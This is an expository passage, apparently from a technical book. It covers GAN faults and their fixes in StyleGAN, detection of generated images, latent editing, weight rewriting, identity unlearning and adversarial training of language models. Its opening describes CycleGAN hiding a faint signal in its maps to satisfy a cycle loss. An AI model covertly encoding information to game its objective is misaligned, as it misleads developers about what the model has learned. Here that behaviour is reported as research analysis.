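The signal was faint because the discriminator pushed F to produce images that looked like maps. Without the discriminator, F could have satisfied the cycle loss by returning the photograph unchanged. Chu and colleagues did not remove the discriminator to confirm this, but they proposed an experiment that would help, in which the map has a fourth channel where the networks can store the extra information openly.

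G was largely decoding the roofs and trees from the signal in F's maps, although the pictures alone would suggest that it had learned to infer them. Maps from any other source lack this signal, so the accurate reconstructions are little evidence of how G would handle them. Chu and colleagues advise caution with any loss that passes one network's output through another, including the loss in ordinary GANs.

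### Droplets in StyleGAN's pictures

Many people noticed blobs resembling drops of water in StyleGAN's pictures. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, looked inside the generator and found a droplet even when it was hard to see in the final image. It appeared in the internal grids at a resolution of about 64 by 64 cells, was present in every channel from there on, and grew stronger at higher resolutions. The researchers were puzzled because the discriminator should have been able to detect such a consistent fault.

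They traced it to the normalisation step that StyleGAN applies before each new style. This step measures the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the current image and rescales the channel to a standard size, which erases any information in how strong the channels are relative to one another. A droplet gets around this because the height of its spike controls the strength of the signal everywhere else in the channel. In a grid of 4,096 cells whose values have a standard deviation of 1, changing a single value to 640 raises the standard deviation of the whole grid to about 10, so normalisation shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their size. A spike of 320 would shrink them only to about a fifth.

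The repair, called demodulation, calculates the scale from the weights instead of measuring it in the image. Suppose the style has scaled a channel's two incoming weights to 3 and 4. If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the output will have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the program divides both weights by 5. Because this calculation doesn't use the image, a spike in the image no longer changes the scale of the rest.

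Retraining with this change removed the droplets from both the pictures and the internal grids. They also disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, but the generator would then have lost the ability to mix the styles of different faces. In the original StyleGAN, the droplet failed to form in perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were severely corrupted. The generator depended on the droplet, which may be why training never removed it. Even if the discriminator did penalise droplets, weakening them would first have made the pictures worse.

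FID barely changed after the repair, going from 4.40 to 4.39 on faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 on cars. A developer who relied on the score would have had no reason to look for the fault on faces, or to think anything had been fixed.

*Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports the same droplets in a different kind of generator. It adopts StyleGAN2's explanation but proposes another fix, which keeps the normalisation and limits the scale and shift that the network applies afterwards. Because the paper borrowed the explanation, it is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

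### Texture that stays behind when the face moves

StyleGAN2 had a different fault that was easy to miss in still pictures. When the latent vector changes gradually, the head turns, but much of the fine texture of hair or skin stays at the same pixels. In 2019, Karras and colleagues had already noticed teeth that stayed aligned with the camera while the face turned. They blamed progressive growing, the gradual adding of layers that StyleGAN took over from Progressive GAN. They dropped it from StyleGAN2, but fine texture still stayed in place as the head moved.

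*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) made the fault visible in a still image by averaging many pictures generated from nearly identical latent vectors. The average would be evenly blurred if all the details moved together, but with StyleGAN2, patches of fur stayed sharp.

A texture can stick to pixel positions only if the layers have some information about those positions. The edges of the image and the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel both provide some. A less obvious source is upsampling, the step that enlarges a grid between layers. The simplest method copies each value into a block of two by two cells. Because the copies come in pairs, later layers can distinguish odd columns from even ones. When this happens at every enlargement, the layers receive enough information to compute a pixel's exact coordinates.

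The other main source is aliasing, which occurs when a pattern is too fine for the grid that stores it. If a grid has 10 cells per centimetre, a wave that repeats 9 times per centimetre gives the same values as one that repeats once per centimetre. Moving the fine wave slightly to the right moves the false, coarse wave nine times as far to the left, so the detail no longer moves with the object it belongs to. In a generator, the simple fixed function that each layer applies can create such fine patterns because it puts sharp corners into smooth signals.

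Karras and colleagues redesigned the generator step by step and left the discriminator alone. At each step they measured how closely shifting the generator's internal starting pattern matched shifting the finished picture. They expressed the match in decibels. At 16 decibels, the typical mismatch is about 15% of the range of pixel values, and at 63 it is 0.07%. These are the results for faces at 256 by 256 pixels:

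| Version | FID | Match after shifting (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with a starting pattern that can be shifted | 4.79 | 16.2 |
| Random noise removed | 4.54 | 15.8 |
| Generator simplified | 5.21 | 19.5 |
| Margins around the image, better upsampling | 6.02 | 24.6 |
| Fine patterns filtered out after each layer's fixed function | 6.35 | 30.6 |
| Stronger filtering in all but the last layers | 4.78 | 43.9 |
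| Starting pattern that can move and turn for each image | 4.64 | 45.2 |
| Filters chosen separately for each layer | 4.62 | 63.0 |

Halfway through, the repair had made FID clearly worse. A developer who accepted only changes that lowered the score would have abandoned it.

The finished network, StyleGAN3, scored between 59 and 65 decibels on six collections of images, compared with 14 to 19 for StyleGAN2. Its FID was better on five of the six and slightly worse on the other. In side-by-side videos, the texture moved with the surface. When Karras and colleagues put the random noise back into the finished design, the match fell from 63.0 to 24.5 decibels. StyleGAN3's internal grids also differed from StyleGAN2's, and some contained what looked like a coordinate system attached to the face.

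The discriminator was unlikely to prevent this fault because it scores still pictures and never compares neighbouring frames. A generator can therefore reproduce the distribution of photographs perfectly and still move its texture wrongly. The discriminator may even have caused a fault that remains in StyleGAN3's faces, where the teeth do not move correctly when the head turns. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator happened to give higher scores to images with front teeth at certain pixels, but they did not test this.

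### Traces of upsampling

Upsampling can also leave a trace in a single picture. One common method puts zeros between the existing values and then fills the gaps with a filter. A row of 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5. If the filter keeps each value and adds half of each neighbour, every cell is 5 again. But training sets the filter's weights, and if the filter multiplies each value by 1.02 instead of 1, the row becomes 5.1, 5, 5.1, 5, 5.1, and the picture has a faint ripple that repeats every two pixels. Later layers enlarge the picture further, so a ripple from an earlier layer would repeat every four or eight pixels.

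People rarely notice such ripples, but they show up as bright dots or lines in a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each repeating pattern is present in an image. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied this transform to images from 11 generators, after subtracting a blurred copy of each image to bring out the fine detail. The transforms of real photographs looked much alike, but those for most of the generators contained regular dots or lines.

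They then trained an ordinary image classifier to separate real photographs from the output of Progressive GAN alone. They used 720,000 training images and blurred or compressed some of them at random so that the classifier would not rely on details that such processing destroys. They tested the classifier on the other generators and measured average precision, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. It scored 99.6% on StyleGAN, 84.5% on BigGAN, and 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which appeared after they first wrote the paper.

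Two of the generators, CRN and IMLE, were trained without a discriminator. The classifier scored over 98% on both, so whatever it had learned to recognise in a GAN's pictures was not specific to adversarial training. All 11 generators build their pictures by repeated upsampling and convolution, so that shared structure is the more likely source.

The experiment does not prove that the classifier relied on ripples from upsampling. Progressive GAN's own images contained few visible dots or lines, and the classifier still recognised them perfectly after heavy blurring, so it must also have used coarser differences. Neural networks can detect these differences, since a standard classifier learned them easily. Wang and colleagues point out that GAN training stops before the generator beats the discriminator. Some of the traces may have remained because training ended before it removed them.

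### Detecting generated images today

Wang and colleagues were right to include "for now" in their title. They warned that better training might remove the traces, that social media sites compress and resize pictures, and that a forger needs only one image that escapes detection. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring (2020) were less optimistic in *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios*, concluding that detectors of this type were not yet robust enough for use outside the laboratory.

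In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the 2019 classifier on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. They also retrained it on 12,660 images from the new collection, half of them real, and tested the retrained version on two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37 (from *Fleet*, 2026).

| Version and test images | Accuracy | Generated images caught | Real images recognised |
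|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, AIGI-26 | 52.8% | 9.4% | 96.2% |
| Retrained, AIGI-26 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| Retrained, DailyBench | 66.1% | 83.5% | 48.8% |
| Retrained, Treasure-37 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 56.0% |

The original classifier missed nine out of ten generated images, and most of the other off-the-shelf detectors that Ding and colleagues tested were also close to guessing. Since retraining restored much of the accuracy, recent generated images must still differ systematically from the real ones in the collection, though not in the ways that made Progressive GAN's images detectable. On new collections (the last two rows), the retrained classifier still caught most of the generated images but also flagged about half of the real ones as generated, which suggests that some of these differences came from the original collection and not from the generators.

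Images from older GANs remain easy to detect. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.93% on a 2023 benchmark that includes Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN along with early diffusion models.

Other recent results are more encouraging. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors fail on new generators because they memorise the fingerprints of old ones. It adds that many detectors depend on fine detail, which generators are getting better at imitating and which resizing or compression destroys. The paper's own detector is a slightly adjusted version of DINOv3, which ROAD's discriminator also uses. On images from 14 generators that it had not trained on, it scored a generated image higher than a real one 97.4% of the time on average. This measures how well it ranks images,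 but a newsroom would also have to choose a cut-off score, and the best one may differ between sources.

Fake pictures that have circulated as evidence about real events are harder to detect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media in *WildAIGC-Bench*, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten detectors that examine only the image had an average balanced accuracy of 58%, where 50% is guessing, and caught 28% of the fakes. Many of these pictures were compressed or were screenshots, and some were real photographs with one small part changed, which leaves few traces to find.

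General-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text did better, averaging 73% with a best result of 79%. They sometimes used knowledge of the event. One model correctly judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake, partly because the sign had survived the real fire. This kind of judgement would still work if a generator left no statistical trace, but it reveals nothing about how the generator made the picture.

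### Found late, explained well

Developers discovered these behaviors late and partly by luck. Chu and colleagues got their clue from dots on a roof. StyleGAN's developers published the cause of the droplets a year after releasing the model, and the explanation of the sticking texture came 18 months after StyleGAN2. Neither fault had shown up in the training losses.

Yet the explanations of the droplets and the sticking texture are among the best available for any GAN. For each fault, the developers identified the operation responsible, changed it and saw the fault disappear. They could also bring back much of the position-dependence by restoring the noise. By comparison, researchers know which units produce trees but not why training created those units.

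These successes may not extend to the rest of the network. Both faults came from operations that people had written, and nobody can read millions of trained weights the way a designer can read those operations. Karras and colleagues did not trace how the weights produced a spike of the right height, and did not need to, since their new design made the spike useless. Chu and colleagues did not decipher the signal in CycleGAN's maps either. They could add a tree by copying a change from one version of a map to another, but the same change did not reliably produce a tree on an entirely different map.

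A detector can show that generated images still differ from real ones in some undiscovered way. StyleGAN2 had no droplet artifacts and did not use progressive growing, but Wang and colleagues' classifier detected its images almost perfectly without having trained on them. The classifier's score did not show which difference it was using.

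## Steering and correcting a trained generator

StyleGAN's developers removed the droplets and the sticking texture by redesigning the generator and training it again. Many users have only the finished weights, and a complete training run is a lot of computation just to remove a watermark. With less computation, a user can restrict the generator's latent vectors, edit them one picture at a time, alter a few of its weights, or train it a little further so that it no longer produces images of a particular person.

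### Restricting the latent vectors

The lightest intervention limits the generator's input without changing the network. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) called this the truncation trick. The program draws each latent number from a bell curve as usual, but redraws any number whose size exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, about a third of the numbers need redrawing. This removes the rarest values, on which the generator was trained least.

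A lower threshold gives better individual pictures and less variety. These are the scores for the deeper version of BigGAN at 256 by 256 pixels:

| Setting | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 6.9 | 171 |
| Truncation with the best FID | 7.0 | 203 |
| Truncation that matches the Inception Score of real photographs | 8.1 | 233 |
| Truncation with the highest Inception Score | 27 | 317 |

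When a model receives the class as an input, the Inception Score does not penalise a lack of variety within a class, so it keeps rising as the pictures become more typical. In the last row it is well above the score of real photographs, while FID, which penalises missing variety, has become four times worse.

Users can truncate a generator's input without knowing what any latent number does, and the extra computation is negligible. But some of the larger models then produced oversaturated pictures. Only 16% of Brock and colleagues' models tolerated truncation. Adding a small training penalty that discourages the filters in a layer from resembling each other raised this to 60%.

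For StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues truncated the intermediate vector w instead:

new w = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of all w vectors. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, at ψ = 0.5 every vector moves halfway towards the average, and at ψ = 0 every picture shows the same average face. This worked reliably without changing the training, but it reduces variety. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) reports that StyleGAN2's FID rose from about 37 to about 81 at ψ = 0.5. Both figures are far above StyleGAN2's usual scores, so the evaluation must have differed, but the gap between them is large.

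### Correcting a skewed mix

Truncation removes some groups of people from the generated pictures before others. Suppose a generator draws a member of a certain group only when w lies more than 1.75 standard deviations from the average in one direction. If these distances follow a bell curve, that happens in 4% of pictures. Setting ψ = 0.5 halves each distance, so w must lie more than 3.5 standard deviations out before truncation, which happens in about one in 4,300 pictures.

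*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) examined how truncation affects the racial mix of faces generated by StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets. Without truncation, the generated faces kept the racial mix of the training photographs. Truncation made the imbalance in that mix worse, and at ψ = 0.5 one group's share fell from 4% to 0%. The first step in correcting a skewed generator is therefore to check whether truncation is on.

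If the user needs truncation, a separate average for each kind of picture may help. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) describes a generator that takes a condition such as "flower paintings". Moving w towards the overall average gradually erased this condition from the pictures, while moving it towards the average for flower paintings preserved it. The same method could in principle keep a minority group in the output, if the developer can tell which vectors belong to it.

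A user can also correct the mix by selecting from the generated pictures. If 4 of 100 generated faces belong to a group and the user wants a share of 20%, they can keep those 4 and 16 of the other 96. This requires generating five faces for each one kept, and a classifier that recognises the group reliably. Selection cannot add variety, so if the generator can produce only a few faces of that kind, they will repeat. Moving some vectors along a latent direction discards fewer pictures, but may also change correlated attributes.

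Since StyleGAN2-ADA reproduced the mix of faces in its training data, balancing the photographs before training should correct its output. This requires new data and a new training run, and it may not work for every GAN, because the DCGAN that Jain and colleagues trained on photographs of engineering professors produced far fewer non-white faces than its training set contained.

### Editing a real photograph

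For a generated face, the program already has the latent vector and can add a smile by adding another vector to it. To edit a photograph, the user must first find a latent vector that makes the generator reproduce it, a step called inversion. One method is to start from a guess and repeatedly generate a picture, compare it with the photograph, and use the gradient to correct the vector. Another is to train a second network, an encoder, to output the vector in a single pass. The iterative search usually reproduces the photograph more closely but takes much longer for each picture.

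Many photographs have no good match in W. StyleGAN normally feeds the same vector w, of 512 numbers, to all its layers, and a generator of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images takes it as input 18 times. If these 18 inputs can differ from one another and take values that the mapping network would never produce, the user can adjust 9,216 numbers and reproduce photographs much more faithfully.

However, the resulting codes are harder to edit. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) showed this with pictures of cars in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*. They generated a car from a vector in W, then found a code in the larger space that gave a similar picture. Edits that worked on the original vector warped the car when applied to the second code. The picture alone therefore does not determine how the generator will respond to an edit.

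Their encoder stays close to W in two ways. First, it starts by giving every layer the same vector and gradually learns small differences between layers, with a penalty on the size of those differences. Second, it trains against a small discriminator that learns to distinguish its vectors from those of the mapping network. Nobody has a formula for what a typical vector in W looks like, so the criterion is again learned through adversarial training.

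Tov and colleagues compared this encoder with one that had neither constraint. In a study with 87 people, participants saw pairs of pictures and chose the more realistic one:

| | Faces | Cars | Horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error, unconstrained encoder | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Pixel error, encoder that stays near W | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Preferred the reconstruction near W | 56% | 74% | 93.5% |
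| Preferred the edited picture near W | 86% | 82% | 86.5% |

The unconstrained encoder reproduced faces and horses more exactly. In one example it kept a horse's saddle but gave the animal an unrealistic head. People still preferred the pictures from the encoder that stays near W, by a wide margin after editing.

Measured by FID, the ranking was reversed on edited faces, where the unconstrained encoder scored 62 and the one near W scored a worse 81. Tov and colleagues explain this with an imaginary encoder that reproduces every face perfectly but adds a convincing beard to all the men. Each picture would look real, but FID would worsen because the collection as a whole had changed.

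The trade-off also appears in longer searches. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that extra search steps on one photograph improve the reconstruction but make the result harder to edit, possibly because the search overfits to that photograph.

### Rewriting one rule

Editing a latent vector changes one picture, but editing a generator's weights can change every picture it makes. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) edits the weights of one layer, which it treats as a memory. At each position in the picture, the numbers entering the layer form a key, and the layer's weights turn the key into a value, which determines the shapes drawn there. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for those keys should change all towers.

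The difficulty is to leave everything else alone. Suppose that a key has only two numbers and that the layer has stored two keys, (1, 0) for a tower top and (0.6, 0.8) for a wall. One of the layer's output numbers makes shapes pointed, and at present it is 0 for both keys. The developer wants it to be 1 for tower tops. Adding 1 to the weight on the key's first number would achieve this, but the wall's key also has 0.6 in that position, so walls would become 0.6 pointed. If the developer also subtracts 0.75 from the weight on the second number, the results are:

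tower top: 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1

wall: 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0

The general rule for finding such a change is

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

W is the table of weights and k is the key to change. C is the sum of each key multiplied by its own transpose (kkᵀ), taken over all the keys that the layer normally receives. C⁻¹k, which is (1, −0.75) in the example, sets the direction of the change, and Λ sets its size for each output number.

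A typical layer of this kind has keys of 512 numbers, values of 2,304 numbers and about 1.18 million weights. With the direction fixed, only the 2,304 numbers in Λ remain to be chosen, which is why the method can generalise from a single example. Real layers also contain steps other than multiplication, so the program finds Λ by gradient descent. The layer receives far more than 512 different keys, so the formula cannot preserve all their values exactly. It instead minimises the total error over all stored keys. Rare keys contribute little to that total, so the formula preserves their values least accurately.

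The user of Bau and colleagues' program needs no mathematics:

1. Copy an object from one generated picture, such as a rider's helmet.
2. Paste it into another picture, for instance on a horse's head.
3. Mark a few similar places in other pictures, such as the heads of other horses.

The program changes the weights in about eight seconds, and afterwards the generator puts hats on horses in general. The user has to know what should change and where, but not how the earlier layers determine that a location is a horse's head.

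In one test, they edited a StyleGAN2 church generator to replace domes with pointed spires, and in another to replace them with trees. They measured success on 10,000 pictures by the share of the dome area that changed as intended. For side effects, they used LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features, outside the domes:

| Method | Domes changed to spires | Change elsewhere | Domes changed to trees | Change elsewhere |
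|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed direction | 92% | 0.02 | 49% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 81% | 0.29 | 41% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.31 |

Allowing the program to change more weights made both the edit and the side effects worse, because it could fit the few examples without learning a general rule. Even with the restricted edit, people who compared pictures before and after the change to spires found the original more realistic 64% of the time. Replacing domes with trees was harder than replacing them with spires, and left about half the dome area unchanged.

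Rewriting also corrected a fault that the generator had copied from its data. Some training photographs carried watermarks, and so did some generated churches. Bau and colleagues counted visible watermark text in 1,000 pictures:

| Version | In the middle | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 26 |
| 30 text units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 text units off | 0 | 4 |
| One layer rewritten | 0 | 0 |

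Switching off 60 units began to distort the buildings, so those units must do more than draw text. Rewriting the layer left the buildings mostly unchanged. Even with no watermarks found in 1,000 pictures, the true rate could still be up to about 3 per 1,000.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extends the same kind of update from generators to image classifiers.

### Removing a person

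A person may ask a developer to stop a generator from producing their face. Methods for granting such requests are called machine unlearning, but the term covers two goals. According to *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026), data unlearning aims for the model that would have resulted from training without certain examples. Class unlearning only makes the model produce noise or something irrelevant in place of an unwanted category. Retraining without the person's photographs is certain to achieve the first goal, but few developers could afford to retrain for every request.

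Recent work on GANs removes identities from EG3D, a face generator based on StyleGAN2 that can show a head from different angles. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, build on a 2024 method called GUIDE, and the steps are:

1. Use an encoder to find the latent vector for one photograph of the person.
2. Choose a substitute face on the opposite side of the average. If the person's vector lies 5 units from the average and the chosen distance is 10, the substitute lies 10 units away in the other direction.
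3. Train the generator to produce the substitute from the person's vector, and to make matching changes for nearby vectors.
4. At the same time, train it to give the same results as before for randomly drawn vectors.

GUIDE changes all 28.2 million weights of the generator. LEGATO leaves them unchanged and inserts small trainable networks, called adapters, after each resolution stage. Each adapter changes the stage's output in several small steps, and a penalty keeps successive steps similar. LEGATO trains only 1.5 million weights, and each update takes a third as long as in GUIDE.

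To measure success, Chen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare the pictures that the same latent vectors produced before and after unlearning. A similarity near 0 means that the network no longer sees a resemblance. They also tested other photographs of the same person and measured how much FID worsened for the remaining faces:

| Method | Similarity, photograph used in unlearning | Similarity, other photographs | Rise in FID |
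|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.02 | 0.23 | 3.36 |
| DoCo, adapted from diffusion models | −0.03 | 0.16 | 5.73 |
| Ordinary adapters | −0.01 | 0.16 | 2.22 |
| LEGATO | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.78 |

Every method did worse on photographs it had not used. A similarity of 0.18 is more or less serious depending on the threshold at which a recognition system reports a match. LEGATO protected the other faces better than ordinary adapters did, but it removed the person slightly less thoroughly.

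Chen and colleagues also claim that the step size of their adapters lets a developer control how strongly the generator forgets, but their measurements support this only weakly. When they raised the step size from 0.1 to 1, the similarity for other photographs fell only from 0.18 to 0.15. The rise in FID varied more, from 1.78 at a step size of 0.4 to 3.22 at 1, so the step size mainly controlled how much the generated images of other people were damaged.

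Removing several people is harder. After GUIDE removed three, the similarity was 0.28 on the photographs used in unlearning and 0.47 on others, so the faces had partly returned. With LEGATO, the similarities were −0.02 and 0.20. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports removing up to 200 people by learning a separate substitute for each.

### Gone or only hidden

A low similarity score shows that certain latent vectors no longer produce the person's face, but the generator may still be able to produce it. LEGATO leaves the original generator's weights unchanged, so anyone with the model file could presumably remove the adapters and recover that generator. LEGATO may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it would offer little protection if the company published the weights.

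The celebrity test shows the difference between the two goals especially clearly. Chen and colleagues took the photographs from CelebA-HQ, but the generator had trained on FFHQ. If a person's photographs were never in the training data, they had no influence on the generator to remove. Unlearning in this test therefore means blocking an output, regardless of where it came from.

The substitute can also reveal that the developer removed someone. If the generator replaces every removed person with the same average face, a user who submits a photograph and gets that face back learns that the person asked for removal. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection to GUIDE and to methods that replace a person with noise. Their method trains a network to choose a plausible substitute for each person, one that keeps the general look but that a recognition system identifies as someone else.

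A stricter test would search for the face. Chen and colleagues partly do this by adding random noise to the latent vectors, and LEGATO's similarity stayed at 0.17 on other photographs. An opponent could search more thoroughly by running a full inversion on the altered generator. But recovering the face this way would be hard to interpret, because with 9,216 adjustable numbers StyleGAN can reproduce almost any face, including those of people absent from its training data. The test therefore needs strangers for comparison, since the person's face should be no easier to recover than theirs.

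The natural standard for data unlearning is a generator trained from scratch without the person's images. Comparing this generator with the unlearned one image by image would show little, because two GAN training runs can assign different faces to the same latent vector. A developer could instead run Webster and colleagues' identity test on both, to see whether the removed person still appears unusually often.

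Models other than GANs have similar problems. *UNO* (Mandal, 2025) requires unlearning to remove the influence of the unwanted data, maintain image quality, preserve the remaining data's influence on the weights, and take few training steps. Unlearning in text-to-image models often fails the simpler requirements. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that some methods left models still able to produce nudity after supposedly removing it, while others caused models to omit unrelated parts of the prompt or badly damaged the image. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) considers a harder case, where the developer has the trained model but none of the data it should remember.

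### Controls that depend on the design

Most of the editing methods above rely on features that StyleGAN's developers built in. Huang and colleagues removed these features when they simplified StyleGAN2 into R3GAN, including the mapping network and its space W, the styles that act on each layer, and the training with mixed styles. R3GAN makes better faces by FID, but its developers say it is unsuitable for image editing or controllable generation as it stands, because it lacks features for easy inversion and for changing one property at a time.

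FID does not measure how easily a user can edit the pictures, so R3GAN's scores do not reflect its reduced editability. Huang and colleagues knowingly accepted this drawback for the sake of simplicity, because they wanted a minimal starting point for later work.

R3GAN can probably still be controlled to some extent. Like R3GAN, BigGAN has no W, but truncation worked on some versions of it and GANSpace found useful directions in it. Bau and colleagues also rewrote a rule in Progressive GAN, which has no style inputs. These methods might work on R3GAN, though perhaps less cleanly than on StyleGAN.

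Users of diffusion models mostly steer by describing the picture they want, and they use guidance to set how closely the output follows the description. They don't have to search for latent directions, and text can control anything that captions commonly mention. A latent direction makes only one kind of change, but the user can adjust the amount, for example to make the same face look slightly older. Text is less exact, and the output does not always match it. Even with guidance and adversarial finishing, the text-to-image model that Lin and colleagues tested failed some of GenEval's simple prompts.

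A GAN trained on captioned images can also be controlled with text. *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) presents GigaGAN, which generates pictures from prompts in one pass. Truncation affects it much as guidance affects a diffusion model. With more truncation, the pictures matched their prompts better, as measured by CLIP, but FID worsened because they became less varied. Users of either kind of model can therefore trade variety for a closer match to the prompt without knowing how the network turns a word into a shape.

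### Where side effects appear

A developer using any of these methods needs a way to recognise the intended change and examples of what should stay the same. Side effects tend to appear in cases those examples do not cover. Unlearning methods usually protect faces generated from random latent vectors, few of which lie close to the person being removed. Nguyen and colleagues found that faces near a removed person were the most likely to deteriorate, while those further away usually stayed the same. An average over thousands of random faces could easily hide this deterioration.

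Their remedy is to sample vectors around each removed person and estimate how much every weight matters for the pictures there. A penalty then makes the important weights expensive to change:

penalty = ½ · sum over weights of F · (new weight − old weight)²

F is the estimated importance of a weight. Changing a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if F is 10, and 0.0005 if F is 0.1. The developer can use this penalty without knowing what any weight does. The penalty protects the faces near the removed person because somebody had noticed that those faces were at risk.

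Changing a generator can also help to explain it. In a generator of kitchen scenes, adding a window to a wall made shiny tabletops brighter, much as real light would. Bau and colleagues used 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in their windows to search for a change to a single layer that would reverse this effect. After they changed that layer's weights along one direction, adding a window made the reflections dimmer. The link between windows and reflections can therefore be reversed at that layer. But they found the direction by gradient descent, and the result does not explain how the network carries information from the wall to the table, or what else in a kitchen depends on the same weights.

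## Adversarial training of language models

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token of existing text. This training needs no discriminator, because it uses a fixed loss and the model assigns a likelihood to every text. Recent methods add a discriminator in a later stage of training, when developers have examples of good answers but no formula for what makes an answer good.

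The method used to train image generators fails for text at the step where the generator draws a token. If a pixel has the value 0.50, the discriminator's gradient may indicate that 0.51 would score higher, and a small change to the generator's weights can produce 0.51. But no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the gradient cannot pass back through the drawn text to the generator's weights.

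### A score in place of a gradient

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. The program draws a text, has the discriminator score it, and makes that text more likely in proportion to the score:

change in weights = learning rate × score × gradient of log P(text)

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and the discriminator scores "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2. Each time the model draws a word, training makes that word more likely, but drawing "yes" has four times the effect of drawing "no", so "yes" becomes more common over many draws.

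This signal contains much less information than the one an image generator receives. StyleGAN's discriminator supplies a correction for each of about three million pixel values, but here the generator receives only one number for a whole text. Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison with counterfeiters fits text generators better than image generators, because a text generator learns only how well its forgery did.

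A discriminator that scores finished texts also does not directly show which word lowered the score. SeqGAN estimates a reward for each word by having the generator complete the text several times from that point and averaging the discriminator's scores. If the completions of "The cat" average 0.6 and those of "The cat the" average 0.1, the second "the" gets a low reward. According to *Generative adversarial networks in time series* (2021), SeqGAN outperformed a similar network trained only on likelihood and one trained by reinforcement learning on BLEU, a fixed measure of overlap with reference texts. *Neural Text Generation* (2018) called SeqGAN's results promising and listed several successors.

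### Learning from another model's answers

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator to train small models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Outsiders can read GPT-5-Chat's answers but not its token probabilities. The usual approach is to fine-tune the small model (the student) to predict the answers of GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) token by token. The student is then trained only to continue the teacher's text, although in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

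Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), lets the student practise on its own answers:

1. Collect GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real conversations.
2. Make the discriminator from a copy of the student, with an extra output that gives a score for a whole answer.
3. Warm up both networks for one pass through the data. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score them above the student's.
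4. For each prompt, have the student write eight answers and the discriminator score them.
5. Make the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.
6. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's and update the discriminator to score the teacher's higher.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for two more passes.

The discriminator uses a relativistic loss, which is applied to the difference between the teacher's score and the student's. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter student, this loss gave better results than the classic loss, 48.9 against 47.9 on the scale used below.

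GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the results. It rated each answer against one that it had written itself, so a score of 50 appears to mean that the two were equally good. On 500 prompts kept out of training, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored as follows:

| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
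| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also did better than fine-tuning on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes lowered the score. The fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that it had learned the teacher's wording more than its way of answering.

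The scores may overstate the benefit of GAD, however. The largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so length may account for some of the gain. The scale is also not very sensitive, since the largest student scored within a point of GPT-5-Chat on the three other sets of prompts before any distillation. Human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons, though length can influence people too.

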